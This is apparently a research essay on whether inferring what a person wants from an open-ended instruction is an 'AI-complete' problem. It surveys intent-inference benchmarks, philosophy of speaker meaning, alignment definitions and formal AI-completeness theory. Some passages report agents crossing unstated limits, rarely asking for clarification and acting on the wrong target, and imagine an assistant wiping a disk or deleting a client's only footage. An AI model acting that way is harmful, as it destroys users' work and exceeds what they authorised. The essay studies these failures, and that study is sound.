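# Is Faithful Intent Inference for Open-Ended Tasks an AI-Complete Problem?

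## The question and what faithful intent inference means

Intent inference is the task of working out what a person wants done from an instruction that leaves most of it unsaid. People routinely do this for one another, mostly without noticing, and users now expect it of AI assistants. Some people think a machine could do it reliably for any task only if it had general human-level ability. Such a problem is called "AI-complete", which roughly means that solving it would amount to solving artificial intelligence as a whole. The label matters in practice because developers sometimes defend a system as safe on the grounds that it is only a narrow tool, and an assistant that correctly interprets any request may not be narrow.

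A team lead might ask an AI assistant with access to the office network to "free up space on the team's server before Monday". She hasn't said which files it may delete, and the candidates could include last year's build outputs, the home folder of a colleague who has left and the only copy of a client's footage. She also hasn't said whom it must ask first, or whether it may compress files, move them elsewhere or buy more storage instead. How much space she needs and how firm the deadline is depend on why she chose Monday. If a large data import starts that morning, she needs a particular number of gigabytes by then, whereas Tuesday would do if Monday is simply the day she is back at her desk.

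*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps of this kind by what is missing: the goal (the final state and what counts as done), the context (which objects, inputs and tools are involved) or the constraints (which actions the person permits, whose approval they need and what must be preserved). The server request has all three kinds of gap. To measure the effect of each, Huang and colleagues wrote complete instructions for 48 practical computer tasks, then six more versions of each task that blurred or removed one kind of information. They ran five language models on these tasks, each in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. With complete instructions, the agents finished 77 percent of runs and almost never violated a constraint. With the goal missing, they finished 14 percent. With only the constraints missing, they finished as often as with complete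 instructions, but no run both completed the task and stayed within the constraints.

In that last result, the agents were held to restrictions that the experimenters had removed from the request. Where nothing else in the setting hinted at a restriction, nobody could have inferred it. A careful human assistant would have asked. In three of the four harnesses, the agents asked for clarification in only about a tenth of the underspecified runs, and in the fourth they asked in about a quarter.

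An assistant can find some of the missing information for itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56 percent of them, the opening instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, an agent could have inferred 52 percent from the project itself, and the rest had to come from a person.

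### Four things a machine might recover

A machine that receives the server request could try to recover any of four things, and people arguing about "intent" often switch between them.

| What a machine might recover | In the server example |
|---|---|
| Sentence meaning: what the words mean in English, whoever utters them | Free space on the server should increase before Monday. Deleting one file satisfies this, and so does wiping the disk. |
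| Speaker meaning: what this person means by the words on this occasion | The assistant should clear enough unneeded material off the server the team builds on, by this coming Monday. |
| Purpose: why the person wants it | A data import on Monday needs 300 gigabytes. |
| Reflective preference: what the person would want after careful thought, knowing the relevant facts | Perhaps a rule for retiring old files and a larger disk, or no import at all. |

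These can differ in ordinary cases. An assistant that learned about the import could rent outside storage for it, which would serve the lead's purpose without doing what she asked. Liu and colleagues give a case where the difference is more dangerous. A user whose checkout page keeps timing out asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a retry would charge the customer twice. The user did want retries, but had not thought about double charges and would have immediately ruled them out if asked.

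Some proposals aim directly at reflective preference. The essay *Alignment* suggests giving a language-model agent the goal of doing what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted". That goal is much harder to meet than the lead's request.

Intent here means what the person giving an instruction wants done, including limits they would insist on but did not state. It covers speaker meaning, includes purpose only where that settles what counts as done or what is off limits, and excludes reflective preference. Sentence meaning alone would be too weak a standard, since an assistant that wiped the disk would have complied. Reflective preference would be too demanding, since nobody, including the lead, knows what they would conclude after months of thought. Requiring an assistant to recover it would make the problem harder than anything people do for each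 other, and would come close to deciding the AI-completeness question by definition. Colleagues routinely recover intent as defined here, and the speaker can usually confirm or correct it in a sentence.

An action crosses an unstated limit if the person, on hearing it proposed, would say "of course not that" without long deliberation. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on such limits with 205 scenarios built around constraints that speakers expect listeners to supply, such as privacy boundaries, accessibility needs and the avoidance of catastrophic side effects. An agent could discover each constraint by exploring the simulated setting. The best of the 16 models tested in early 2026 passed 48.3 percent of the scenarios.

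### Grice's definition of speaker meaning

The standard account of speaker meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1957 separated what a sentence means in general from what a particular speaker means by uttering it. Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, sets the account out in clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if and only if the speaker intends:

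1. that the utterance produce some response in an audience;
2. that the audience recognise intention (1);
3. that this recognition be at least part of the audience's reason for the response.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), Grice held in 1968 that someone who makes a request intends the hearer to form an intention and hopes the hearer will carry it out. In the server example, the lead intends the assistant to think that she intends the space to be freed, and to adopt that aim partly for that reason. These conditions describe the lead's state of mind, so she need only treat the assistant as something that responds to reasons, whether or not it actually does.

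Clause (3) rules out cases like Herod's. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John is dead and no doubt intending her to recognize that intention. But she believes it because she sees the head, so Grice denied that Herod *meant* that John was dead. Similarly, if a lead left a full-disk alarm running where the assistant would detect it, the assistant might free up space, but the lead would not have asked it to.

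Philosophers have found two problems with the definition. One concerns concealment. In a case adapted from Stephen Schiffer, Alice wants Bob out of the room and sings raucously. She intends him to leave partly because he recognises that she wants him to, but she also intends him not to realise that she is relying on this recognition. All three clauses of the definition hold, but Alice has not told Bob to leave. P. F. Strawson had already proposed a further clause, which a University of Washington handout lists beside the original, requiring the hearer to recognise the second intention too. Schiffer built a new counterexample for each clause that might be added, and concluded that the speaker's intentions must be common knowledge between the two parties, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. This problem matters little for a plain instruction to an assistant,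 where the speaker has nothing to hide.

Recanati's own objection, which matters more here, is that people can ask for something without intending that anyone do it. William Alston, whom Recanati quotes, imagines someone who issues an order because it is their job while openly saying that they do not want it obeyed. The team lead might be passing on a demand from head office that she hopes will lapse. An assistant could then understand the request perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants.

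Grice's definition is also too narrow here because it covers only what the speaker intends the hearer to recognise. When the lead typed her request, she was not thinking about the client's footage, so she had no intention about it for the assistant to recognise. "Leave the footage alone" was not part of what she meant in Grice's sense, but it is plainly part of what she wants. So intent has to include unstated limits as well as speaker meaning, and an assistant cannot work out those limits from a theory of communication alone.

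### Trying to do what someone wants

Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have their own definitions of this goal. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a bad side effect and still be aligned, because "aligned" describes the assistant's motives, not knowledge or ability.

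The phrase "trying to do what the operator wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de re* and *de dicto*. On the *de re* reading, the operator wants some particular thing and the system is trying to do that thing. On the *de dicto* reading, the system is trying to do whatever the operator wants, and may be mistaken about what that is. Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes the operator likes apples, when the operator prefers oranges, and this still counts as aligned behaviour. An assistant that deleted the client's footage because it sincerely believed the lead had finished with it would also count as aligned.

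Faithful intent inference requires success on the *de re* reading, which means the assistant has to identify the thing the lead actually wants. A system could be fully aligned in Christiano's sense and still be poor at this. Conversely, a system might work out exactly what the lead wants and do something else. Christiano's definition does cover clarifying questions to some extent. An aligned system would decide whether to ask about apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be, though it might misjudge that too.

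The line between motive and competence may not always be clear. If an assistant erased the server every time someone asked for space, few people would still say it was trying to do what they wanted. Christiano admitted that the definition was imprecise and that "what the operator wants" was even harder to specify than "trying". The line is still clear enough to use for ordinary mistakes.

Seth Herd, a writer on alignment, draws a different distinction in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*. He separates value alignment, in which an autonomous system has values close enough to those of humans, from personal intent alignment, in which a system follows the instructions or short-term wishes of particular people. His work on instruction following makes a finer distinction between learning what someone wants and learning what they tend to mean by what they say.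 In his example, a good employee may be certain that the boss longs for a holiday, but does not clear the boss's calendar for a month without asking. Likewise, an assistant might correctly conclude that the team lead would be happier without a server to look after. Moving everything to a cloud provider and switching the machine off might give her something she wants, but she did not mean that by "free up space".

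Intent as defined above stays on Herd's side of that line but adds the unstated limits. A commenter on Herd's essay objected that the line is a continuum, because the more common sense a system brings to "do what I mean", the closer it comes to acting on the person's deep, long-term values. This is partly right, since knowing what the lead would insist on takes some knowledge of what she cares about, though the assistant doesn't need to know everything she cares about. To leave the footage alone, it has to know that the footage is the only copy and that a client is paying for it, but it doesn't need to know her views on how to live.

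### Whether there is an intent to infer

In the essay *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (October 2025), Joe Rogero made a more radical objection, arguing that people and institutions do not have a coherent, unified intent. Every natural-language instruction is ambiguous, so the system must either use its own judgement or ask for clarification, and the answer will be ambiguous too. Instructions also conflict. A developer who wants code that is both fast and easy to maintain has to give up some of one for the other, and the system must anticipate which trade-off the developer would want, even in cases the developer has never considered. In extreme cases, it must distinguish a passing want from what the person would endorse on reflection, and refuse the former. Rogero concluded that intent alignment either expands into "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they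 knew more and had thought longer, or breaks down. In the terms used above, any serious attempt to infer speaker meaning ends up having to infer reflective preference.

The best reply begins with the difference between wanting and intending. People often have conflicting desires without being confused. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work list consistency among the features that distinguish intentions from desires, so someone may want to be in two cities on Monday but cannot sensibly plan on both. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman describes people as planning creatures who frequently settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing one of several conflicting options that look equally attractive given their desires and beliefs. The team lead may wish she could keep every file and also wish the disk were empty, but by giving the instruction she has settled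 that some files will go. Her wishes do conflict, but that does not leave her intent undefined.

Bratman's account also helps explain where unstated limits come from. His *Rational Planning Agency* describes plans as partial: they settle some questions about the future, leave the means open, and rule out means that conflict with them. If the lead already plans to give the server's access logs to an auditor in March, that plan rules out deleting the logs now, even though she never mentioned them and wasn't thinking of them. Much of what an assistant has to infer is which other plans the new one must fit. Those plans have often left traces in calendars, messages and file names, which an assistant can read.

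The reply does not cover questions that none of the lead's plans settle. In those cases there is no intent to discover, and a machine that reported one would be inventing it. Herd, answering Rogero, agreed that aligning a system to people's long-term intentions is close to incoherent because people have few of them, and he limited his own proposal to cases where someone has formed a specific short-term intent. Rogero's point is also stronger for organisations than for individuals. One member of a team may want the old builds gone while another depends on them, and nobody may have decided between the two. The objection therefore survives as a constraint on the success criterion, which has to accept "there is no settled answer here" as a correct result.

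### What "faithful" and "open-ended" require

Faithful intent inference means working out a person's intent correctly, or recognising that it is unclear, at a stated level of reliability. Reliability is measured over a chosen population of instructions and their settings. The correct output for each instruction is the person's intent if the evidence the assistant can obtain settles it, and otherwise a report of what remains open. That evidence includes the words, the files, the records and whatever the assistant knows about the speaker. A system is faithful at 99 percent if it gives the correct output in at least 99 percent of cases.

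This rules out always guessing what the user wants, because the evidence is sometimes insufficient. It also rules out always declaring the request unclear, because a little investigation would settle a large share of requests, according to Liu and colleagues' figures.

The level has to be stated because "reliably" can mean very different things. For an assistant that handles fifty instructions a day, 99 percent means one misreading every two days, and 99.9 percent means one every twenty days. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd judged that even one failure in a thousand would be far too many for a system on which safety depends, though he added that built-in checks might make an agent more tolerant of errors. No human assistant would meet a 100 percent criterion. A single rate also treats a needless question and a lost archive as equal errors, so it cannot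 replace an assessment of how serious each mistake is.

"Open-ended" describes the range of tasks, not the difficulty of any one of them. An open-ended task comes from no fixed list, and nobody can write down in advance all the considerations that might bear on it. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a Symbolics Lisp Machine command named DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". After mistyping a command, the user could enter DWIM, and the machine would try to work out the intended one. It succeeded surprisingly often. This intent inference required nothing like general intelligence, because the user could only have meant an operation the machine already had. The same column includes the view that understanding the intent behind instructions requires understanding intelligence itself. If that is true of any version of intent inference, it is true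 of the version for open-ended tasks.

Three requests show how the criteria work. The first, "empty the recycle bin on the build server", is easy. The evidence is enough to establish what the speaker wants, and an assistant that replied with questions about scope would be failing. But even this request can come up in an open-ended range of situations. The company's lawyers may have ordered staff to preserve everything on that machine because of a lawsuit, and no programmer listing the steps for emptying a bin would have included a check for that. Handling the usual case correctly is therefore little evidence that an assistant would handle the unusual one.

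The original server request is ambiguous. Suppose the team has two servers. If one is nearly full and the other almost empty, a faithful assistant works out which one the lead meant without asking her. If both are nearly full, it has to tell her that they are. Current agents have trouble with the second case. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on instructions for administering software systems, separately varying how clearly the instructions expressed the intended action and identified the target. Agents coped with vague wording as long as it could refer to only one thing. When the instruction didn't identify the target, they picked a plausible object from the surroundings and acted on the wrong one.

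The last request, "free up 300 gigabytes by Monday, but don't delete, move or compress anything", is impossible to carry out literally if no new disk is available. The lead may have meant "don't touch anything people are using". In that case her intent is consistent despite the wording, and a good assistant infers it from evidence such as a cache that nobody has opened in two years. Or she may not have noticed that she can't have both the space and the files. Then she hasn't decided between them, and the faithful response is to point out the conflict and let her choose. Telling these situations apart takes knowledge of disks, of the team's work and of how people talk when they are in a hurry.

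That mixture of knowledge makes the AI-completeness claim plausible. Inference also has to be kept separate from execution, the other half of following an instruction, because an assistant might understand exactly what the lead wants but lack the skill or access rights to do it.

The argument that faithful intent inference for open-ended tasks is AI-complete, and that this matters for safety, combines three claims. The first is that language understanding, common sense and intent inference reduce to one another, so a machine with one of these abilities could use it to obtain the others. The second is that a system that reliably follows instructions of any kind must have general capability, meaning competence across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The third is that this undermines any safety case that relies on the system being narrow. A safety case is a structured argument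 by which developers try to show that a system is acceptably safe. The third claim depends on the second and hardly at all on the first. If following any instruction takes general capability, an assistant that does it is not narrow, whether or not its language understanding could be efficiently converted into common sense.

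## What it means to call a problem AI-complete

The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. NP is the class of problems, such as Sudoku, whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, even if finding a solution might take far longer. "Efficiently" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes impractical. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that solves A by calling on a solver for B. Theorists call that solver an oracle because they assume it answers correctly without specifying how. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. Thousands of seemingly unrelated problems in physics, biology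 and industrial planning have this property, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), so an efficient method for any one of them would yield efficient methods for all. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

### How AI researchers borrowed the term

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s. Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming and computation called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and explained that anyone who solved one AI problem could solve all the others. This idea comes from NP-completeness, which complexity theorists had supported with explicit reductions. AI researchers did not try to formalise their version until 2003.

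The term "AI-complete" entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric Raymond, in 1991. The entry applies it to problems that are "just too hard" because solving them "presupposes" human-level machine intelligence. Its examples are human-level vision and language use. According to both the 1991 and 2003 versions, which differ on this point only in the year given, these problems look self-contained, but every attempt to solve them so far had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need.

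In 1992 Stuart Shapiro listed four AI-complete areas in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*. Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), quotes the reason for each.

| Area | Shapiro's reason |
|---|---|
| Natural language understanding | It takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. |
| Problem solving | Every area of AI consists of problems to solve, so all of AI involves problem solving and search. |
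| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Reasoning means using stored knowledge to produce more knowledge. Together, representation and reasoning are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. |
| Vision | If "interpreting" an image has a broad enough meaning, it may take general intelligence, and doing it correctly implies general intelligence. |

None of these reasons is a reduction. Problem solving qualifies only because it is another name for the whole field, and vision qualifies only if "interpreting" a picture covers nearly everything a person might conclude from it. The language entry is the most relevant to intent inference, but its argument is incomplete. Understanding language may well require encyclopedic knowledge, but that doesn't imply that a system that understands language can do everything else an intelligent system does with that knowledge.

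### Attempts at a formal definition

Luis von Ahn and colleagues made the first attempt at a definition in 2003, while working on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Yampolskiy quotes their definition, in which an AI problem consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution over those instances and a correct answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to answer with an accuracy above a given threshold. The problem is hard if no current program reaches that threshold within a given time and "the AI community agrees" that such a program is difficult to find.

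Yampolskiy remarks that this definition makes hardness a matter of democratic consensus. Expert agreement is good enough for a CAPTCHA, which only has to last until someone breaks it, but it can't show that solving one problem would help with another. The definition does state a level of accuracy, which Yampolskiy's own does not.

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) introduces the human-assisted Turing machine, an ordinary computer that can ask a human questions. The complexity of a problem is a pair of quantities, which *Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort* (Crouser, Franklin and colleagues, 2017) describes as the number of questions the machine asks the human and the amount of computation it does itself. Both depend on the size of the input, and the aim is to minimise them over all correct algorithms.

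Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013), in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*, retell an example from Shahaf and Amir. A machine has to label n samples, each with a numerical value. The correct label is 1 if the value is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. The machine doesn't know the threshold, but a person can label any sample correctly on sight. The machine could ask the person about every sample, which takes n questions. Or it could sort the samples by value, which takes about n log n steps, and ask about the middle one. The answer gives the labels for half the samples, and the machine then asks about the middle of the other half, and so on. For a thousand samples, this takes about ten questions.

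Shahaf and Amir applied the same accounting to standard AI problems. Their results appear in *AI-complete* (2009), a copy of Wikipedia's article at the time. Recognising printed text takes a fixed number of questions to the human, however long the text is. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden party and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The number of questions to the human is then proportional to the length of the conversation. If the human can't remember earlier messages, the machine has to resend the conversation each time, and its own work grows with the square of the length.

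This approach is useful for tracking progress because it measures how much of a problem still needs a person. As Crouser, Ottley and Chang point out, its basic form assumes that the person is always right, but people get tired and make mistakes. Shahaf and Amir also defined a version in which the person is right only with some probability. The person also can't ask the machine for more information before answering. This is a serious limitation for intent inference, because a careful assistant who doesn't know which server the team lead means will ask her.

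Yampolskiy's definitions are the closest to the NP-complete original. They begin with a "human oracle", a function that takes in a string of text or data and returns another. It can compute anything that any human mind can compute. An AI problem is any problem this oracle can solve. From there:

- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every AI problem into it.
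- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. People may be unable to solve it, and Yampolskiy puts programming from arbitrary descriptions in this class.
- A problem is AI-easy if a computer with an oracle for some AI problem can solve it in polynomial time.

### The proof that the Turing test is AI-complete

In his proof, Yampolskiy first shows that the Turing test is an AI problem, because passing it means performing like a human, which the human oracle does by definition. He then shows that every AI problem can be converted into a Turing test. Each problem has an input string that describes it and an output string that solves it, so the judge can use the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. The conversion is polynomial because rewriting a problem as a question takes little time.

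Yampolskiy then extends the result to other problems. Question answering is AI-complete because someone with a perfect question-answering system could use it to pass the Turing test, by turning each of the judge's remarks into a question and sending back the system's answer. The questions must be allowed to include information from earlier in the conversation. Without that requirement, Yampolskiy notes, they could already be handled by IBM's Watson, which had done remarkably well against human *Jeopardy!* champions. Speech understanding is also AI-complete, because someone with a perfect speech-understanding system could use it to answer written questions by having text-to-speech software read them aloud to it. Chess is not AI-complete, because a chessboard holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question.

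The conversion in the second step changes the problem very little. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) summarises it as "framing the problem as a question". By contrast, a standard reduction between NP problems turns a logical formula into a network of points and lines. The network can be coloured with three colours, with no two linked points the same, exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. It is surprising that a program designed only to colour networks can therefore solve logic problems. Reducing a problem to the Turing test brings no such surprise, because the judge could ask about anything from the start.

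In Yampolskiy's defence, complexity theory has catch-all problems too. One is to decide whether any input will make a given program output "yes" within a given time, which is NP-complete almost by definition. The theory became valuable because researchers went on to reduce such problems to narrow ones about networks and timetables. Yampolskiy's later reductions don't reach narrow problems. One of them turns a question into a speech-understanding problem by reading it aloud. This changes only the question's format, and the reduction works only if "speech understanding" includes knowing the answer to whatever the speaker asked, as well as transcribing the words.

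Aaronson discusses the opposite kind of empty reduction, in which the reduction itself solves the problem. His example is the claim by some philosophers that a waterfall could count as playing chess, since someone could label its physical states to match the steps of a chess program. Aaronson replies that getting chess moves out of a waterfall would require a procedure for encoding positions and decoding moves, and that this procedure would almost certainly solve the chess problem by itself. Complexity theory has a similar difficulty. A polynomial-time reduction between problems solvable in polynomial time can ignore the oracle and just solve the problem, so theorists require the reduction to use less computing power than the problems it connects.

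Yampolskiy's reduction easily meets that requirement, since rewording a question takes hardly any computing power and the oracle does the rest of the computation. Aaronson makes a more directly relevant point about the waterfall problem. If it were defined so that encoding its inputs and outputs meant solving chess, it would no longer be reasonable to call it only a waterfall problem. Likewise, a "speech-understanding" problem that includes answering every possible question is only partly about speech.

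The same trick would not show that intent inference is AI-complete, because a system can infer what an instruction asks for without solving the problem written into it. If someone types "prove that there are infinitely many primes", a question-answering system has to produce a proof, but a system that only infers intent succeeds once it reports that the person wants a proof of that theorem. Finding the proof is part of execution. Even with the request "delete the folder named after the answer to this puzzle", a colleague who can't solve the puzzle still knows what the speaker wants.

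### Whose mind is the oracle?

Yampolskiy's human oracle combines the abilities of all human minds, so it speaks every language and is an expert in every field. No person could match this oracle, and a machine could have human-level general intelligence without matching it. Yampolskiy also suggests an alternative oracle that gives the average human answer.

The choice of oracle affects whether the proof works, because the Turing test measures whether a machine seems human, not whether its answers are right. If the judge asks for a diagnosis of a rare disease, most people would say they don't know, and a machine that says the same can pass. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* cites the idea that a machine taking the test would not try to get arithmetic problems right, and concludes that designers must deliberately limit a machine's abilities for it to pass. A machine can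 therefore pass without solving the problem that the judge's question encodes. Repairing the proof would require the judge to demand the best answer any human could give, and almost every human would fail that test.

In intent inference, the combined oracle already knows which server the team lead meant, because her mind is one of those that make it up. An assistant has to work this out from the evidence, so the fair standard is an oracle modelled on a typical colleague, which would have to do the same and would sometimes have to report that the request was unclear.

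The vagueness of "anything a human mind can compute" also limits what anyone can prove. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) raises this objection to an attempted proof that learning humanlike behaviour from data is intractable. A mathematical proof that reduces a problem to one about human behaviour needs a rigorous definition of that behaviour. Without one, researchers could at best check the reduction empirically. This applies both to arguments that machine intelligence is unachievable and to Yampolskiy's argument that the Turing test is AI-complete.

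### Solvers that make mistakes

Yampolskiy's definitions of the three classes include no error rate, but in practice any system that infers intent will make mistakes, and a reduction may call the system many times. Suppose a solver is right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and a reduction needs 100 correct answers. All 100 will be correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For the reduction to succeed 99 percent of the time, the solver would have to be about 99.99 percent reliable on each call. So solving one AI-complete problem at a given level of reliability does not guarantee solving another at the same level.

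The Turing-test reduction avoids this problem for single questions because it makes only one call, but the problem remains in a long project, where each step depends on having interpreted the previous request correctly.

If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the errors are independent, asking each one three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent. The chain of 100 then succeeds about 97 percent of the time, or about 99.9 percent if each question is asked five times.

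*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) models the oracle as a group of AI models whose answers vary randomly. The cost of using it depends on the number of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) builds on this model and distinguishes between fresh and cached responses. A fresh-response oracle gives an independent answer each time. If a program is deciding between two possibilities and the answers carry some information about which is true, its error rate falls exponentially with the number of calls. Repeated calls don't help with a cached-response oracle, because it repeats its first answer.

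Asking a model the same question again helps only if its answers depend on the fact in question. If the lead's message gives no clue about which of two full servers she means, a model might choose the first 80 percent of the time, whichever one she has in mind. Asking it a thousand times would show how often it chooses the first server, but not which one she means. The assistant needs new evidence, which might come from the files or from the lead herself.

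Wang also separates tasks in which the program can score its own output from those in which it can't. A program that writes code and has a good set of tests can keep generating new versions until one passes. Everyday chatbot use usually has no such score, and the user judges the result afterwards. Intent inference is mostly like this, so the lead might not discover until Monday that the assistant cleared the wrong server.

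### Three claims behind the label

People who call a problem AI-complete may be making any of three claims. The equivalence claim is that a solver for this problem could, with little extra work, be used to solve all other AI-complete problems. Mueller made this claim in 1987, and LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, similarly describes solving an AI-complete problem as equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence. The weaker prerequisite claim is that the problem cannot be solved without general intelligence. This is the meaning of "presupposes" in the Jargon File and of "AGI-bound", a term Demasi and colleagues introduced in 2010 for problems that require human-level intelligence. The timing claim, the weakest, is a forecast that nobody will solve the problem before general AI exists. Everyday usage often supports only this claim, since people usually use the term to convey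 how hard a problem seems, as the Alignment Forum's *ai complete* acknowledges.

These claims need different kinds of support. The equivalence claim requires a description of how to get from the solver to everything else. The prerequisite claim requires an argument about every possible way of solving the problem, including ways nobody has thought of. The timing claim requires only good evidence about the likely order of discoveries. The prerequisite claim implies the timing claim, but not the reverse, since general AI might come first simply because researchers put more effort into it.

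For a safety case that relies on a system being narrow, the prerequisite claim matters most, and the equivalence claim hardly matters.

Machine translation shows how one of the three claims can hold without the others. The 2009 Wikipedia article used translation as its main example of an AI-complete problem. The article argued that an accurate translator must follow the author's reasoning, know the commonplace facts that human translators know, and model the author's goals, intentions and feelings. Translating a metaphor might even require understanding how the ocean makes people feel. The article concluded that translating as well as humans do may require "strong AI", meaning machines as intelligent as people. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a related argument about translation decades earlier.

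By the late 2010s, millions of people were using dedicated machine translation systems to read foreign news and write to customers abroad, but nobody could turn those systems into general problem solvers with a little extra work. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper on translation. Researchers reused that design, but they had to train new models on much broader data to get broader abilities. Translation at the level the dedicated systems reached therefore counts against the equivalence claim.

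The systems that made translation routine had little ability to do anything else, which also counts against the prerequisite claim for ordinary text. A defender can reply that the original claim was about translating as well as humans do, including contracts with deliberate ambiguities and poems about the sea. Success with news stories doesn't refute that claim. The prerequisite claim may be false for most of the sentences people want translated and true for the rest, so testing it requires specifying the range of texts and the acceptable error rate.

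The timing claim fails for everyday translation, which became routine before anyone had built a general AI. For the hardest texts, the answer depends on whether the language models that now translate them count as general AI. If they do, general AI and expert translation may have arrived together, as the forecast allowed. But that would not show that translation required general intelligence, because the models' developers were trying to build general systems anyway.

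## Whether language understanding and common sense require each other

Translation also prompted one of the earliest arguments that understanding language takes common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge of objects, events and people that speakers take for granted. The argument has three premises:

1. Sentences are often ambiguous.
2. People resolve the ambiguity with knowledge of the world.
3. No bounded store of such knowledge is enough.

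A machine that understands language as well as people do must therefore have open-ended common sense. A converse argument is that people can put commonsense questions into words, so a machine that fully understood language could answer them. If both arguments worked, a solver for either problem would also solve the other.

### From language to common sense

The classic example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), where a little boy has been looking for his toy box and finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader picks the enclosure, and a translator must too, because the target language is very unlikely to have one word for both.

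In 1949 Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that only intelligent readers can do this. His story about a toy box in a pen doesn't mention sizes, but readers already know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen and small enough to fit inside a playpen. A program that linked "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but would get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

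Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine this knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical" because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. For example, someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on.

This is the weakest part of the argument. A very short program can compare any two numbers, so it can produce all of those facts about chairs without storing them. Human memory is finite too. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might one day draw the same inferences as a person, but objected that nobody knew how to make it draw them when a person would. The third premise is therefore better read as the claim that nobody can list in advance which facts will be relevant to a sentence. That is a serious problem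 for programmers who write knowledge down by hand, but it doesn't rule out a machine that learns which facts matter. Language models now routinely interpret the sentence about the box, which Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could do.

He also admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and was willing to believe that whole articles contain none. But he argued that as long as they sometimes occur, a machine needs a human editor to match a qualified translator. Even in 1960, the argument was about the few hardest sentences rather than typical ones.

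Terry Winograd gave the other standard example in his 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the difference seems to come from what readers know about permits and violence. Officials who fear violence have a reason to refuse a permit. They would also have a reason if the demonstrators advocated violence, but rarely if the demonstrators only feared it. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that "no purely linguistic clue suffices".

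Linguistic clues do matter, though. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) cites a variant by the linguist Andrew Kehler: "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators, although readers know just as much about city councils as they did with the original sentence. Sentence structure can therefore override knowledge of the world, so the second premise is only partly true.

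Davis and Marcus also showed how far a machine could get without this knowledge. In June 2015 Google Translate rendered "The telephone is working" into German correctly, using the verb for functioning. For "The telephone on the desk is working", it used the verb for labouring. The system relied on which words tend to appear close together, so adding three words was enough to cause the error. Davis and Marcus listed the logical complexity of apparently simple situations among the obstacles to doing better. In *The Godfather*, Tom Hagen has a severed horse's head put in Jack Woltz's bed. To follow the scene, viewers must see that Hagen expected Woltz to realise that Hagen could just as easily have him killed.

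### Putting common sense into words

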